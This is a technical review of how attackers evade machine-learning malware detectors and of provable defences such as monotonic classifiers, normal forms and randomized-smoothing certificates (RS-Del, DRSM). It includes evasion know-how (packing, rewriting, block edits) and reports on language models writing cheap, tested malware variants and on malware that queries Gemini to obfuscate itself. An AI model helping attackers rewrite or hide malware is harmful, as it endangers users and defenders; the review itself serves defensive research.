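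Researchers have been altering the existing parts of Android malware for over a decade. The survey by Berger and colleagues includes an attack from 2012 that reduced antivirus detection by at least 73% and one from 2013 that reduced it by 100%. Neither attack was tested to see whether the altered apps still worked, so some undetected apps may have been broken and therefore harmless.

Scano and colleagues make the same complaint about most later work. Many researchers checked only that an altered app could be installed and opened, but malicious code often runs in the background and can fail without any visible sign. To test their own attack, DroidBreaker, they ran the original and altered apps and compared their log messages and sequences of calls to Android functions. An altered app counted as working only if its behaviour matched the original's. Under this stricter check, the attack still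 roughly halved detections by the commercial scanners on VirusTotal.

This is the best evidence that an attacker can change incriminating parts of working Android malware and gain from it. It applies less directly to monotonic classifiers, because the attack combines hiding with additions, whose effect a monotonic classifier would cancel. The halving doesn't show how much hiding would achieve alone. Several scanners can also still flag an app after the count is halved. Comparing two runs checks only the behaviour that occurs in them, so malware that waits for a command from its operator could pass even if its response to that command were broken.

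### Whether AI has made rewriting cheaper

Abusnaina and colleagues called rewriting mostly manual in 2023, but a language model can now do some of the work. *The Infinite Mutation Engine* (Hortea, Varlese and colleagues, 2026) measured how much variety Claude Opus 4.6, a commercial model, produces when it writes the same data-stealing program repeatedly. The researchers kept only versions that passed functional tests. These cost $0.41 each in model fees, or $0.73 when the researchers asked for a design unlike the earlier ones. With that request, the versions varied so much that a program for grouping similar code left at least 88% of them ungrouped for three of the four components.

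Despite this variety, one static signature detected every version, because it matched the connections between the four components, which the model had kept the same each time. This is encouraging for defenders, but the result may depend on the experiment's design, which required separate components with fixed connections. Hortea and colleagues warn that a program written as a single piece might not contain a similar pattern to match.

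The cost figures also omit the case that matters most for an existing malware family, which is rewriting a detected program while preserving everything it does. The model instead wrote new code from a description. Hortea and colleagues also did not measure whether a classifier trained on malware would miss the new versions. Models small enough to run cheaply on an attacker's own machine were poor substitutes. The best of the seven they tested produced a working version of one component in 5.1% of 2,480 attempts. But the largest had only 1.5 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model, so the test is weak evidence about larger models that anyone can download.

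Security companies have seen little of this in real attacks. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks' research group, Unit 42, collected 405 malware samples with some link to AI, even one as slight as "ChatGPT" in a file name. Only 12 samples appeared on customers' computers, and Unit 42 describes none of them as rewriting its own code. Seven of the 12 were versions of one ransomware program, FunkSec, built within six days, a pace Unit 42 takes as a sign of help from a language model.

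The count covers only one company's customers, and the observations end in June 2025, more than a year before the report appeared. It also excludes malware that the company's products missed and AI-written code that carries no trace of its origin. The missing AI-written code is the more serious problem for estimating how often attackers rewrite, because when an author uses a model to rewrite a program before releasing it, nobody has a reason to classify the result as AI-written.

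Google has found malware that queries a language model while it runs. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) described PROMPTFLUX, which asks Google's Gemini model for ways to obfuscate its own code. Unfinished features suggested that it was still in development or testing. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in February, describes a second program, HONESTCUE, which requests source code from Gemini and compiles it in memory. The file that a static classifier reads therefore never contains the second-stage code, but it does contain the request to Gemini, which the classifier can use as a feature. Google judged such malware experimental and had seen nothing that fundamentally changed the threat. Neither Google nor Unit 42 gives a rate for self-modifying malware, but both describe a small number of cases, mostly prototypes.

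### Why attackers might not bother

Pierazzi and colleagues note that heavy obfuscation may itself make an app look suspicious, and Unit 42 reports a case where it did. A malicious recipe program with a valid-looking signature reached more than 50 organisations, and the nearly perfect randomness of its contents was one of the signs that exposed it. How useful this signal is to a defender depends on how often legitimate developers obfuscate their apps too. By Asghari and Zhao's count, a rule that flagged every packed app would flag about 2% of the apps in the store outside China, which is already twice Drebin's false positive rate of 1%, and almost 60% of those in the Chinese store.

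Gimenez and colleagues note that many attackers buy ready-made malware and may not have its source code. Those buyers are unlikely to rewrite the malware from source, but they can still pack it, because packing works on the finished file. Eight of the families that Vitale and colleagues studied were each packed with at least 15 different packers. The seller, who has the source, can also rewrite the program once and supply the new version to every customer.

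Altering malware also risks breaking it, and Scano and colleagues did find crashes. This risk matters more to researchers, who report the share of files they altered successfully, than to criminals, who can discard the failures and release one version that works. Automated tests find those failures cheaply. Hortea and colleagues paid $0.41 for a working version, including the model's failed attempts and the testing.

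The objection with the most support is that attackers don't need to remove or rewrite anything while additions work, as Fleshman and colleagues argued in 2018. The malware that Vitale and colleagues studied is consistent with this. Data appended to the end of the file was the most common source of variation, present in 47% of samples. When the researchers cut it off, about a quarter of all samples were identical to at least one other. Some of this data is compressed archives or further programs that the malware needs, rather than padding, so attackers can also use it to hide things.

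Once a defender deploys a monotonic classifier, the attacker's easiest remaining option is packing, which requires no source code, knowledge of the classifier or new skills. Defenders should therefore plan for hidden content from the day they deploy such a classifier. They should also prepare for rewriting, but on a longer timescale. A language model can already write a small working program for under a dollar, but the field reports are too old or too narrow to show how many attackers use models this way.

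## What a guarantee against rewriting would have to say

If a monotonic classifier labels a program malicious, it will keep that label no matter what an attacker adds. A guarantee against hiding and rewriting would have to cover more kinds of changes in the same way, so the defender first has to state which ones. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez and colleagues give a definition that works for any set of changes the defender states.

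### Ordering programs by what an attacker can make of them

Let $M$ be the set of transformations available to the attacker, such as inserting unused code, renaming a function or swapping one library call for another. Program $P$ precedes program $P'$, written $P \preceq_M P'$, if some sequence of transformations from $M$ turns $P$ into $P'$. The sequence can be empty, so every program precedes itself. Sequences can also be run one after another, so if $P$ precedes $P'$ and $P'$ precedes $P''$, then $P$ precedes $P''$. These two properties make the relation a preorder. Many pairs of programs are unordered. For example, renaming functions can't turn a calculator into a web browser, or vice versa. Two different programs can also precede each other.

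Suppose a detector extracts features $\varphi(P)$, computes a score $f(\varphi(P))$ and flags the program if the score is at least $t$. The detector is robust against $M$ if, for all programs with $P \preceq_M P'$,

$$f(\varphi(P)) \ge t \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge t$$

The definition doesn't limit the number of transformations or what the attacker knows about the detector. It forbids only transformations that turn a malicious verdict into a benign one. The reverse is allowed, since it doesn't help someone trying to hide malware.

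Robustness in this sense does not imply accuracy. For example, a detector that flags every file or no files is robust. The guarantee covers only malware that the detector flagged before the attack. It is useful only if the detector also has a good detection rate and a low false positive rate.

### Two conditions that are enough

Proposition 1 of Gimenez and colleagues gives a sufficient condition. Suppose that no transformation in $M$ can lower any feature, so that $P \preceq_M P'$ implies $\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P')$ for every feature. Suppose also that the classifier $f$ is monotonic. If the detector flags $P$, then

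$$f(\varphi(P')) \ge f(\varphi(P)) \ge t$$

and it flags $P'$ too. The proof for additions alone is the special case in which $M$ contains only additions.

Rewriting breaks the condition on the features. In an example from Gimenez and colleagues, an attacker replaces a call to one file-creation function with a call to a near-equivalent. If a program called the old function three times and the new one never, the counts go from 3 and 0 to 2 and 1, so the first count falls. The defender can fix this by replacing the two counts with their sum, which stays at 3. Their ERDALT system learns such combinations from altered samples. However, the sum doesn't show which function a program used, so the classifier loses useful information if malware favours one of the two.

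Gimenez and colleagues also tried to meet the condition by hand-picking 40 features of Windows programs whose values are difficult to lower without the source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. They measured accuracy by ROC AUC, which summarises how well the scores separate malware from benign files across all thresholds; 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. On these features, monotonic decision trees reached 76.2%, compared with 92.3% for ordinary ones. Monotonic neural networks reached 69.0%, compared with 89.9% for ordinary ones.

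Eight automated attacks on 200 detected malicious files never evaded the monotonic models or the ordinary neural network, and they evaded the ordinary trees for only 1% of the files. The proof therefore added protection mainly against attacks that the experiment did not include, and it required models that were 16 to 21 points less accurate.

That protection also depends on what the attacker can do without source code. Gimenez and colleagues note that removing an import requires the source code. But packing can hide imports without the source code, so the import count is monotonic only if the defender leaves packing out of $M$.

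### Every robust detector is monotonic in some representation

Proposition 2 partly addresses the concern that these losses make monotonicity a bad way to achieve robustness. According to Gimenez and colleagues, every robust detector's features can be converted into new ones on which a monotonic classifier gives the same output. So if an accurate robust detector exists, an equally accurate monotonic one exists too.

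This gives the defender little, as the simplest version of the construction shows. Take any robust detector, and let $v(P)$ be 1 if it flags $P$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let a new classifier use $v(P)$ as its only feature and flag $P$ when $v(P)$ is 1. The classifier is monotonic, because raising the feature can only turn a benign verdict into a malicious one. The feature is monotonic too, because robustness means that no transformation in $M$ can take $v(P)$ from 1 to 0. But the defender already needs the robust detector to compute the feature.

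The published proof orders programs by their raw scores, which leaves a gap. The proof assumes that a transformation in $M$ never lowers a robust detector's score, but the definition only forbids the score from crossing the threshold. With a threshold of 4, for example, a robust detector's score may fall from 9 to 6. Ordering programs by verdict instead of score closes the gap.

Proposition 2 implies that defenders who are free to choose the features lose nothing by considering only monotonic classifiers. The poor results of the monotonic trees may therefore come from the 40 features. Better features might recover some of the loss, though how much depends on $M$.

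### Programs that must share a verdict

Many rewrites are reversible. For example, an attacker can usually undo renaming or a change from one kind of loop to another. If $P$ and $P'$ each precede the other, robustness applies in both directions, so a detector that flags either program must flag both. More generally, a robust detector must give the same verdict to every program in a group if an attacker can turn any of them into any other.

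Proposition 1 then puts a stricter requirement on the features. If no transformation can lower a feature, then $\varphi(P) \le \varphi(P') \le \varphi(P)$, so the feature must have the same value throughout the group. When the attacker could only add content, monotonic features could still count things, because the attacker couldn't turn a larger program back into a smaller one. Once the attacker can also remove the added content, any feature that records it varies within a group, and the defender has to drop it or combine it with others until the variation disappears.

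One way to get the same verdict for every program in a group is to choose one of them as the group's normal form and convert each file to that form before classifying it. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* (Wang, Alhanahnah and colleagues, 2020) does this for classifiers that identify the author of source code. Its normaliser turns every "for" loop into a "while" loop, for example, and deletes unused functions. It covers 35 of the 42 changes available to a known attack, and it raised accuracy under that attack by as much as 70% over undefended classifiers.

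However, the proof assumes exact normal forms. Finding one can require enumerating every variant of a program, so Wang and colleagues used a faster procedure that only approximates it. They also excluded renaming functions and variables to imitate another author, partly because normalising names would hide much of what distinguishes authors. They worked from source code, which a malware detector rarely has.

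Grouping also limits accuracy, because a group can contain both malware and benign programs. Consider three programs built from the same code, which copies a computer's documents to a server:

- A thief uses the first program to steal documents.
- The second is the same program after the thief has moved to a new server.
- The third is a company's backup tool, which sends the documents to the company's own server.

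If $M$ allows the attacker to replace the server address with any other, the attacker can turn any of the three programs into either of the others. A robust detector must either flag all three and raise a false alarm on the backup tool, or flag none and miss both malicious programs. Better training cannot help, because any detector that separates the programs must use the address, which the attacker can change.

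The defender can avoid the dilemma by defining $M$ more narrowly. A thief gains nothing from a program that sends the documents to the company, so switching to the company's server does not preserve the malicious behaviour. If $M$ allows only servers that the thief controls, the attacker can no longer turn malware into the backup tool, and a detector can pass the tool and still be robust. But the detector must then distinguish the thief's servers from the company's, and the file may not contain enough information to do that.

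Wang and colleagues show that, for reversible changes, the best possible detector gives each group its most common label. Adding a transformation to $M$ can never raise the best achievable accuracy, and it lowers that accuracy when it joins two groups whose most common labels differ. A defender who includes more transformations to be safe may therefore lose accuracy, even with unlimited training data.

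Wang and colleagues also require more than a malware detector needs, because they count any change of label as a successful attack. Under their definition, two programs must share a label even if an attacker can only turn the first into the second and not the reverse. To adapt one of their examples to malware, suppose a rare program makes up 2% of files. An attacker can turn it into a common malicious program or a common benign one, each making up 49% of files, but can't reverse either change. If no label may change, all three programs need the same label, and the detector gets about half the files wrong. The one-sided definition lets the detector label the rare program benign and the other two correctly, so it gets at most 2% of files wrong.

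### What the undecidability results exclude

The most ambitious choice of $M$ is the set of all changes that preserve what a program does. Computability theory rules out a useful guarantee for this choice, though not quite for the reason people usually give.

No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly altered copy of itself. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984) supposes that such a procedure exists. Someone could then write a program that applies the procedure to itself and infects other programs only if the answer is "not a virus", so either answer would be wrong.

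In *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, Selçuk, Orhan and Batur explain a small flaw in this argument. The contradictory program contains the detection procedure, so if the procedure were itself a virus, the answer "virus" would be correct. Cohen later avoided this flaw by proving that a perfect detector could decide whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. This is the halting problem, which no procedure can solve for all programs.

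Cohen used a similar contradiction to show that no procedure can always decide whether two versions of a changing virus are equivalent. Defenders therefore cannot sort all programs into groups with the same behaviour. Research on evasion often avoids this problem by assuming an oracle that can determine whether two files have the same functionality. Li and colleagues write that, in practice, analysts or automated test environments take the oracle's place.

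Cohen's result leaves room for detectors that make mistakes, and every working detector does. But Rice's theorem, from 1951, rules out a guarantee against all behaviour-preserving changes even for a defender who tolerates some errors. The theorem concerns properties that depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property.

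A detector that is robust against every behaviour-preserving change must give the same verdict to all programs that compute the same thing. By Rice's theorem, if such a detector always returns a verdict, it must flag every program or none. This holds however many errors the defender accepts, because the result doesn't depend on the verdicts being correct.

It doesn't help to assume that rewritten malware must run about as fast as the original. In *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, Asperti (2008) extends Rice's theorem to sets that, if they contain a program, also contain every other program with the same behaviour and roughly the same running time. Under weak assumptions, a procedure can decide membership in such a set only if the set contains all programs or none.

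### What they leave possible

These theorems concern all programs, with no limit on memory or running time, and in the argument from Rice's theorem the attacker can use any equivalent program, even one that nobody could find. A guarantee can be easy with a narrower $M$. For example, if the attacker can only replace one file-creation function with another, the classifier can guard against this by adding the two functions' counts together.

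Limits on size or time also make several of the problems decidable. Selçuk and colleagues list detecting viruses of limited length, recognizing rewritten variants of a given program, and detecting unpacking within a limited time. All three are NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, though typical cases may still be easy.

Chess and White, whose work Selçuk and colleagues review, showed that some viruses can rewrite themselves in such a way that no program detects every version without false alarms, even after analysts have fully understood a sample. A detector can still catch every version if it also flags some harmless programs. Cohen's claim that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus is true of a virus with a fixed form.

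Selçuk and colleagues also describe a detector that compares code with templates of malicious behaviour, such as mass mailing. Exact matching is undecidable, so the program returns either "yes" or "don't know". In a test on seven variants from each of three email worm families, it detected every variant from two families but none from the third, because the prototype could not handle calls to a particular Microsoft library. It raised no false alarms on the 97.78% of benign programs that it could convert back into readable instructions. The test is small, but it shows that a detector can work well on particular families even though the general problem is undecidable. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, likewise concludes that researchers should redefine the problem and aim for solutions that work well in practice.

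### Guarantees for a stated class of obfuscations

In the 2008 paper *A Semantics-Based Approach to Malware Detection*, Dalla Preda, Christodorescu and colleagues proved properties of a detector for one class of obfuscations at a time. Their detector compares a program with a known piece of malware. It is complete for a class if it has no misses, meaning that it flags every program containing a variant of the malware produced by an obfuscation in that class. It is sound for the class if it has no false alarms, meaning that every program it flags contains such a variant.

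Completeness requires a detector to catch the known malware and all its variants in the class, while soundness limits what else it may flag. Robustness, as Gimenez and colleagues define it, requires neither. A robust detector may miss the original malware, in which case it may miss the variants too. It may also flag any number of benign programs.

Dalla Preda and colleagues describe a program by its traces, the sequences of states it passes through as it runs. They apply an abstraction, a function that discards details that an obfuscation might change. The detector looks for a part of the program whose abstracted traces include those of the malware. If an obfuscation never changes the abstracted traces of any program, the detector is complete for that obfuscation.

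The same condition does not guarantee that the detector is sound. An abstraction that discards everything gives the same result for all programs, so no obfuscation can change that result. A detector based on this abstraction is complete for every obfuscation, but it flags every program as every piece of malware.

Dalla Preda and colleagues obtain both properties for one large class of obfuscations. They call an obfuscation conservative if each original trace still appears, in order, inside some trace of the new program. Suppose a variable takes the values 1, 3 and 6 while a program runs. An attacker who inserts instructions that change nothing might produce the values 1, 1, 3, 3 and 6. The original sequence is still there, and a detector that ignores the extra steps finds it. Reordering code with added jumps and replacing commands with exact equivalents are also conservative. Any combination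 of conservative changes is conservative too, so both properties hold however many the attacker applies.

This is close to the idea behind monotonic classifiers, applied to execution instead of the file. A conservative change may replace many of a program's bytes, but it only adds steps to its execution traces. The set of malicious sequences that occur in the program can therefore grow but not shrink, as Proposition 1 requires. Renaming variables is not conservative, because it changes the states themselves. Dalla Preda and colleagues handle renaming with a normal form that gives the variables standard names, and prove that the resulting detector is sound and complete for it.

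The main weakness is that the proofs assume perfect analysis tools. No procedure can compute the exact traces of every program, and even recovering the instructions from a finished file can be difficult. If the idealised detector is incomplete for some obfuscation, the real one is too, but proving that the idealised detector is complete does not guarantee that the real one is. Dalla Preda and colleagues also acknowledge that, for any given detector, someone can design an obfuscation that defeats it. The guarantees therefore apply only to the classes of obfuscation specified in their theorems.

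### Three ways to bound the attacker

A defender can limit the number of edits, list the allowed transformations or charge the attacker a cost.

One possible guarantee is that the verdict on a particular file won't change if an attacker makes at most $r$ edits. Edit-distance certificates such as those in *RS-Del* (2023) take this form. The limit $r$ has to vary by file because an attacker can turn any file into any other with enough single-byte edits, so a detector that resisted even one edit on every flagged file would have to flag everything or nothing. A useful detector flags some files and not others, and files near the boundary get a small $r$ or no guarantee. The approach assumes that attackers will make no more than $r$ edits, but packing alone can exceed a small limit.

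A guarantee that lists the attacker's possible transformations doesn't have to limit how often each one is used. It does depend on the list being complete, and Li and colleagues' survey concludes that effective defences often require the defender to know the attacker's set of manipulations. Some methods also need an assumption about features. The proof for ERDALT, for example, requires a finite, known set of feature changes that covers everything the listed transformations can do to any program. Swapping one function call for another meets this condition, because it always lowers one count by one and raises another by one. Packing is harder to describe with such a set, because the features it removes depend on the program.

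A cost model gives each transformation a price and covers every variant whose total price is within a budget $B$. If $c(P, P')$ is the price of the cheapest sequence that turns $P$ into $P'$, the guarantee for a flagged program $P$ is

$$c(P, P') \le B \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\varphi(P')) \ge t$$

A guarantee that gives each change a weight and limits the total includes both of the other forms. In an edit limit, every edit has weight 1. In a list of allowed transformations, those on the list have weight 0 and all others have infinite weight. Intermediate weights are more realistic. If additions have weight 0, swapping a call has weight 1, rewriting from source has weight 50 and the limit is 10, the guarantee covers unlimited additions and up to ten swaps, but no rewriting from source. Reversible changes with weight 0 still create groups of programs that must get the same verdict wherever the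 detector gives this guarantee.

A guarantee based on the attacker's effort assumes that the defender can measure that effort and knows how much of it the attacker will accept. Li and colleagues list a measure of the degree of manipulation among the field's standard assumptions, but the distance between two files may not match the work of producing one from the other. The effort required also changes over time and differs between attackers, depending on whether they have the source code. If language models make rewriting easier, rewrites that were once beyond the attacker's assumed limit may fall within it, and the defender has to recalculate which variants the guarantee covers.

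## Certificates for a limited number of byte edits

To certify a limit of $r$ edits, a defender must prove that no file within $r$ edits of a flagged file gets a benign verdict. There are too many such files to check one by one, since *RS-Del* puts their number above $10^{308}$ for 128 byte edits. The methods in this section instead classify many parts or damaged copies of a file and take a vote, so that a few edits can change only some of the votes.

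### Voting on damaged copies

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier into one that supports such a proof. The defender makes many randomly damaged copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and takes a vote. If two inputs are similar, many of their damaged copies are identical, so the two votes can't differ by much.

Researchers developed the method for images, where the damage is a small random change to every pixel. This doesn't suit programs, because bytes have no meaningful distance between them and an attacker can change the length of a file. RS-Del damages files by deleting bytes at random instead. It works in four steps:

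1. Choose a deletion probability $p$, such as 0.995. To make a copy, delete each byte with probability $p$, independently of the others, and close the gaps. A file of 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,250.
2. Classify 1,000 copies with a MalConv network trained on shortened files. Flag the file if the share of malicious votes reaches a threshold $\nu$, normally one half.
3. Classify another 4,000 copies, and use them to calculate a lower bound $\mu$ on the share of malicious votes that an unlimited number of copies would give.
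4. If $\mu$ is below $\nu$, abstain. Otherwise, compute the certified radius from $\mu$, $\nu$ and $p$.

The bound in the third step holds with 95% confidence, so the certificate for any one file has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

### Why deletion also protects against other edits

Random deletion can erase any difference between two files. Suppose an attacker changes a file's bytes from A B C D E to A B X D E. If random deletion removes the third byte from both versions, both become A B D E, and any further deletions affect them in the same way.

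The longest common subsequence of the two files is A B D E, the longest sequence obtainable from each file by only deleting bytes. It depends on the order of the bytes, not their positions, so inserting a byte leaves it intact even though the rest of the file shifts.

Suppose the attacker makes $i$ insertions, $d$ deletions and $s$ substitutions. The original file has $d+s$ bytes outside the common subsequence, and the altered file has $i+s$. Let $q$ be the share of malicious votes the common subsequence would get as a file of its own.

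All $d+s$ extra bytes disappear from a share $p^{d+s}$ of the original's copies, and $q$ of those copies get a malicious vote. At most, all the other copies get one too, so

$$\mu \le p^{d+s}q + \left(1 - p^{d+s}\right)$$

All $i+s$ extra bytes disappear from a share $p^{i+s}$ of the altered file's copies, and again $q$ of those get a malicious vote. In the worst case, none of the other copies do. The altered file's malicious share $\mu'$ is therefore at least $p^{i+s}q$. Combining the two inequalities to eliminate $q$ gives

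$$\mu' \ge p^{\,i-d}\left(\mu - 1 + p^{\,d+s}\right)$$

This is the bound in Theorem 5 of *RS-Del*, expressed in terms of the attacker's edits. The paper derives it by pairing the deletion patterns that leave the same bytes in both files. The altered file stays flagged if the right-hand side is at least $\nu$. The derivation doesn't depend on how the underlying classifier works, so the bound applies to any classifier.

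### A worked example

Take $p = 0.995$, a malicious share of $\mu = 0.9$ and a threshold of $\nu = 0.5$.

| What the attacker does | Condition for the file to stay flagged | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Only inserts | $0.9 \times 0.995^{i} \ge 0.5$ | 117 bytes |
| Only deletes | $1 - 0.1 / 0.995^{d} \ge 0.5$ | 321 bytes |
| Only substitutes | $0.995^{s} - 0.1 \ge 0.5$ | 101 bytes |
| Any mixture | same as for substitutions, the worst case | 101 bytes |

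The radius is largest for deletion because each byte is already missing from 99.5% of the copies the classifier votes on, so deleting it affects only the remaining 0.5%. Inserted bytes can add material that was in none of the original's copies. A substitution both removes an original byte and inserts a new one.

*RS-Del* counts the edits that turn the altered file back into the original, so the first two figures are easy to swap when reading its table of formulas. The row for deletions gives 117, which applies to an attacker who inserts bytes, and the row for insertions gives 321, which applies to an attacker who deletes them. The direction of counting makes no difference when all three kinds of edit are allowed.

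The larger radius for deletion is of limited use against attackers who remove malicious parts, because cutting bytes out of a Windows program can break its internal pointers. The attacker usually has to repair the pointers, which takes further edits, or overwrite the malicious bytes instead, which counts as substitution.

### How large the radius is compared with the file

The researchers tested RS-Del on two sets of Windows programs. Sleipnir2 combines malware from a public repository with benign programs from a Windows 7 machine with over 300 software packages installed. VTFeed contains files that VirusTotal received during two weeks in 2020. They set the false positive rate to 0.5% in these tests.

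| Dataset | Share of bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median radius | Radius as share of file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleipnir2 | none (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes | 0.026% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes | 0.056% |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes | 0.227% |
| VTFeed | none (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes | 0.005% |
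| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes | 0.012% |

The best compromise on Sleipnir2 was to delete 99.5% of bytes. At that rate, the system classified 91% of test files correctly with a certificate for at least 128 bytes. On VTFeed, accuracy had already dropped by 12 percentage points at a deletion rate of 99%, and the researchers report no higher rate. The 137-byte radius therefore comes only from Sleipnir2, where heavy deletion reduced accuracy less.

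A classifier can work with only 0.5% of a file's bytes. The researchers suggest that this is because some signals, such as file size and the frequency of each byte value, survive deletion, while others occur in several places. If the classifier relies on file size and byte frequencies, packing could change much of its evidence at once.

A radius of 137 bytes covers some realistic removals, such as replacing a server address, changing a date in the header or renaming a few sections. The researchers also ran a commercial set of rules for YARA, a widely used signature tool, on a sample of VTFeed files. In 83% of the matches, fewer than 128 bytes had triggered the rule. An attacker who can change that many bytes can avoid most of these matches, whereas a file with a large enough certificate stays flagged. The comparison doesn't show that attackers would limit themselves to small edits against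 a learned classifier.

Lowering the voting threshold enlarges the radius for malware and shrinks it for benign files, which is a good tradeoff for a defender worried about evasion. When 5% of the votes were enough to flag a file, the median radius for malicious files rose to 578 bytes, while the radius for benign files fell from 137 to 10. The researchers retuned the underlying classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware stayed at about 7%.

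A more accurate classifier would not enlarge the median radius. When the deletion rate is 99.5% and the threshold is one half, even a unanimous vote of 4,000 copies gives a radius of 137 bytes, so at least half the test files had already reached or almost reached unanimity. The formula also shows how the radius depends on the amount of the file that each copy keeps. If a file has $L$ bytes and a copy keeps $k$ of them on average, then $p = 1 - k/L$, and the largest possible radius for arbitrary edits is approximately

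$$\frac{r}{L} \approx \frac{\ln(1/\nu)}{k}$$

With $k = 1{,}250$ and a threshold of 50%, this comes to 0.055% of the file, almost exactly the measured median. To certify changes to 10% of a file, each copy could keep only about 7 bytes. Lowering the threshold to 5% would raise that limit to 30. No classifier seems likely to recognise malware from so few bytes, so this certificate is unlikely ever to cover extensive rewriting.

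Voting also takes a lot of computation. Certifying the VTFeed test set took 500 hours on a single graphics processor, or about a minute per file, while ordinary MalConv classified the whole set in four minutes. The researchers had not optimised their code, but each certificate still requires 5,000 classifications.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improves on RS-Del by raising the deletion rate with the length of the input, so that copies of long inputs all keep roughly the same number of elements. This required a new proof, because an attacker who changes the input's length now also changes the deletion rate. On four text classification tasks, the average radius was over 50% larger than with a fixed rate, with little or no loss of accuracy.

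Huang and colleagues also report that the median number of altered texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. This increase corresponds to only about six more edits at most, because their language model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 word pieces and each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by tens of thousands or more.

They did not test the method on malware, where it could help because programs vary enormously in length. But if every copy keeps $k$ bytes, the formula above limits the radius to the same small share of every file, though the radius in bytes would be larger for longer programs. They describe edit distance as only a "syntactic surrogate" for changes that preserve meaning.

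### Why a small rewrite can use up the budget

Edit distance has no operation for moving a block of bytes. If an attacker moves a 1,000-byte block to another part of a program, the move can count as 1,000 deletions and 1,000 insertions.

Adding a single instruction can also require many byte edits. Many calls in a compiled program store the distance to the function they call. If the new instruction lies between 200 such calls and their targets, all 200 distances change, so the attacker must make over 200 byte edits. Recompiling or packing a program can change most of its bytes.

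RS-Del can count edits in whole instructions instead of bytes. A disassembler, which recovers machine instructions from a compiled file, first groups the bytes of each instruction, and RS-Del then deletes whole groups at random. Bytes outside the code still count one by one. On Sleipnir2, at a deletion rate of 99.5%, the median radius was 137 of these units and the accuracy was 96.8%, slightly better than for single bytes.

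Counting edits by instruction instead of by byte helps when the attacker replaces entire instructions. Replacing forty five-byte instructions can take up to 200 byte edits, which is over the limit, but it takes only 40 instruction edits, well within it. Counting this way doesn't help with the 200 calls, because each one still counts as one changed instruction, and it doesn't help with packing. The certificate measures the distance between the disassembler's outputs, so one edit that makes the disassembler split the following bytes into different instructions can count as many edits.

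The byte limit is also too generous because most files within 137 edits of a working program are broken. No attacker would use them, but the certificate still has to cover them.

The researchers therefore also tested RS-Del against real attacks, most of which made far more edits than it can certify. At the 97% deletion rate they used, the certified radius is at most 22 bytes. The attack closest to rewriting moves blocks of code to another part of the program, and the altered files differed from the originals by a median of 17,200 bytes. When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, RS-Del reduced the attack success rate from 94.1% to 74.5% on VTFeed and from 73.8% to 56.7% on Sleipnir2, so most of the malware still evaded detection. An attacker who could only query the classifier succeeded with 10.9% of the VTFeed files against ordinary MalConv and with none against RS-Del.

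Against other large edits, RS-Del sometimes did worse than ordinary MalConv, so a defender should not expect reliable protection beyond the certified radius. For an attack that fills unused space in the file with chosen bytes, RS-Del lowered the success rate from 96.0% to 43.9% on VTFeed but raised it from 57.9% to 85.3% on Sleipnir2. For an attack that adds megabytes of benign content, it lowered the success rate from 99.2% to 54.1% on Sleipnir2 but raised it from 76.2% to 100% on VTFeed. The VTFeed figures come from only 100 files, but these differences are too large to be explained by chance.

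### Certificates for one large block

De-randomized smoothing can certify much larger changes if they all fall in one contiguous block. It replaces the random copies with fixed pieces of the file. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses an input of exactly two megabytes, padded if necessary. It divides the input into equal windows, classifies each with MalConv and takes a majority vote.

If the windows are $w$ bytes long, a block of $b$ changed bytes can touch at most

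$$\Delta = \lceil b/w \rceil + 1$$

of them, where the brackets mean rounding up. The extra window is there because the block may straddle a boundary. Each window that changes sides takes a vote from one label and gives it to the other, so the margin shrinks by two. If $n_m$ windows vote malicious, $n_b$ vote benign and ties count as malicious, the file stays flagged whenever

$$n_m \ge n_b + 2\Delta$$

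There is no sampling involved, so this certificate is certain and not just 95% likely.

With eight windows, DRSM reached 97.79% accuracy, compared with 98.61% for MalConv. It correctly classified and certified 40.85% of the test files against edits to a block of up to 255 kilobytes. With 24 windows, 53.97% of files had a certificate, but accuracy fell to 90.24% and the certified block was only about a third as large.

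Many files probably lack a certificate because they are small. Windows that contain only padding don't vote, so a file must extend into at least four windows for the condition to hold at $\Delta = 2$. With eight windows, that rules out every file under about 768 kilobytes.

*Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) uses much smaller pieces, down to 512 bytes, and lets the number of pieces grow with file size. Its dataset contains Windows programs up to one megabyte. MalConv with 512-byte pieces classified 96.06% of unaltered files correctly, compared with 96.96% for ordinary MalConv. The table shows the share of files that the 512-byte version classified correctly with a certificate.

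| Size of the change, as share of the original file | Overwritten block | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | not given | 43.1% |
| 100% | not given | 0% |

Insertions need a smaller margin only if they leave the old pieces unchanged, because they then add new votes without changing old ones. An insertion normally shifts every later byte across the boundaries between pieces, which could change every later vote. Saha and colleagues include insertions in their threat model, but their counting argument doesn't cover this shift.

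Gibert and colleagues solve the problem for insertions between sections or at the end of the file. Before classifying the file, they pad the headers and each section to a multiple of the piece size, so every section starts a new piece. Content inserted in the middle of a section would still shift the rest of that section.

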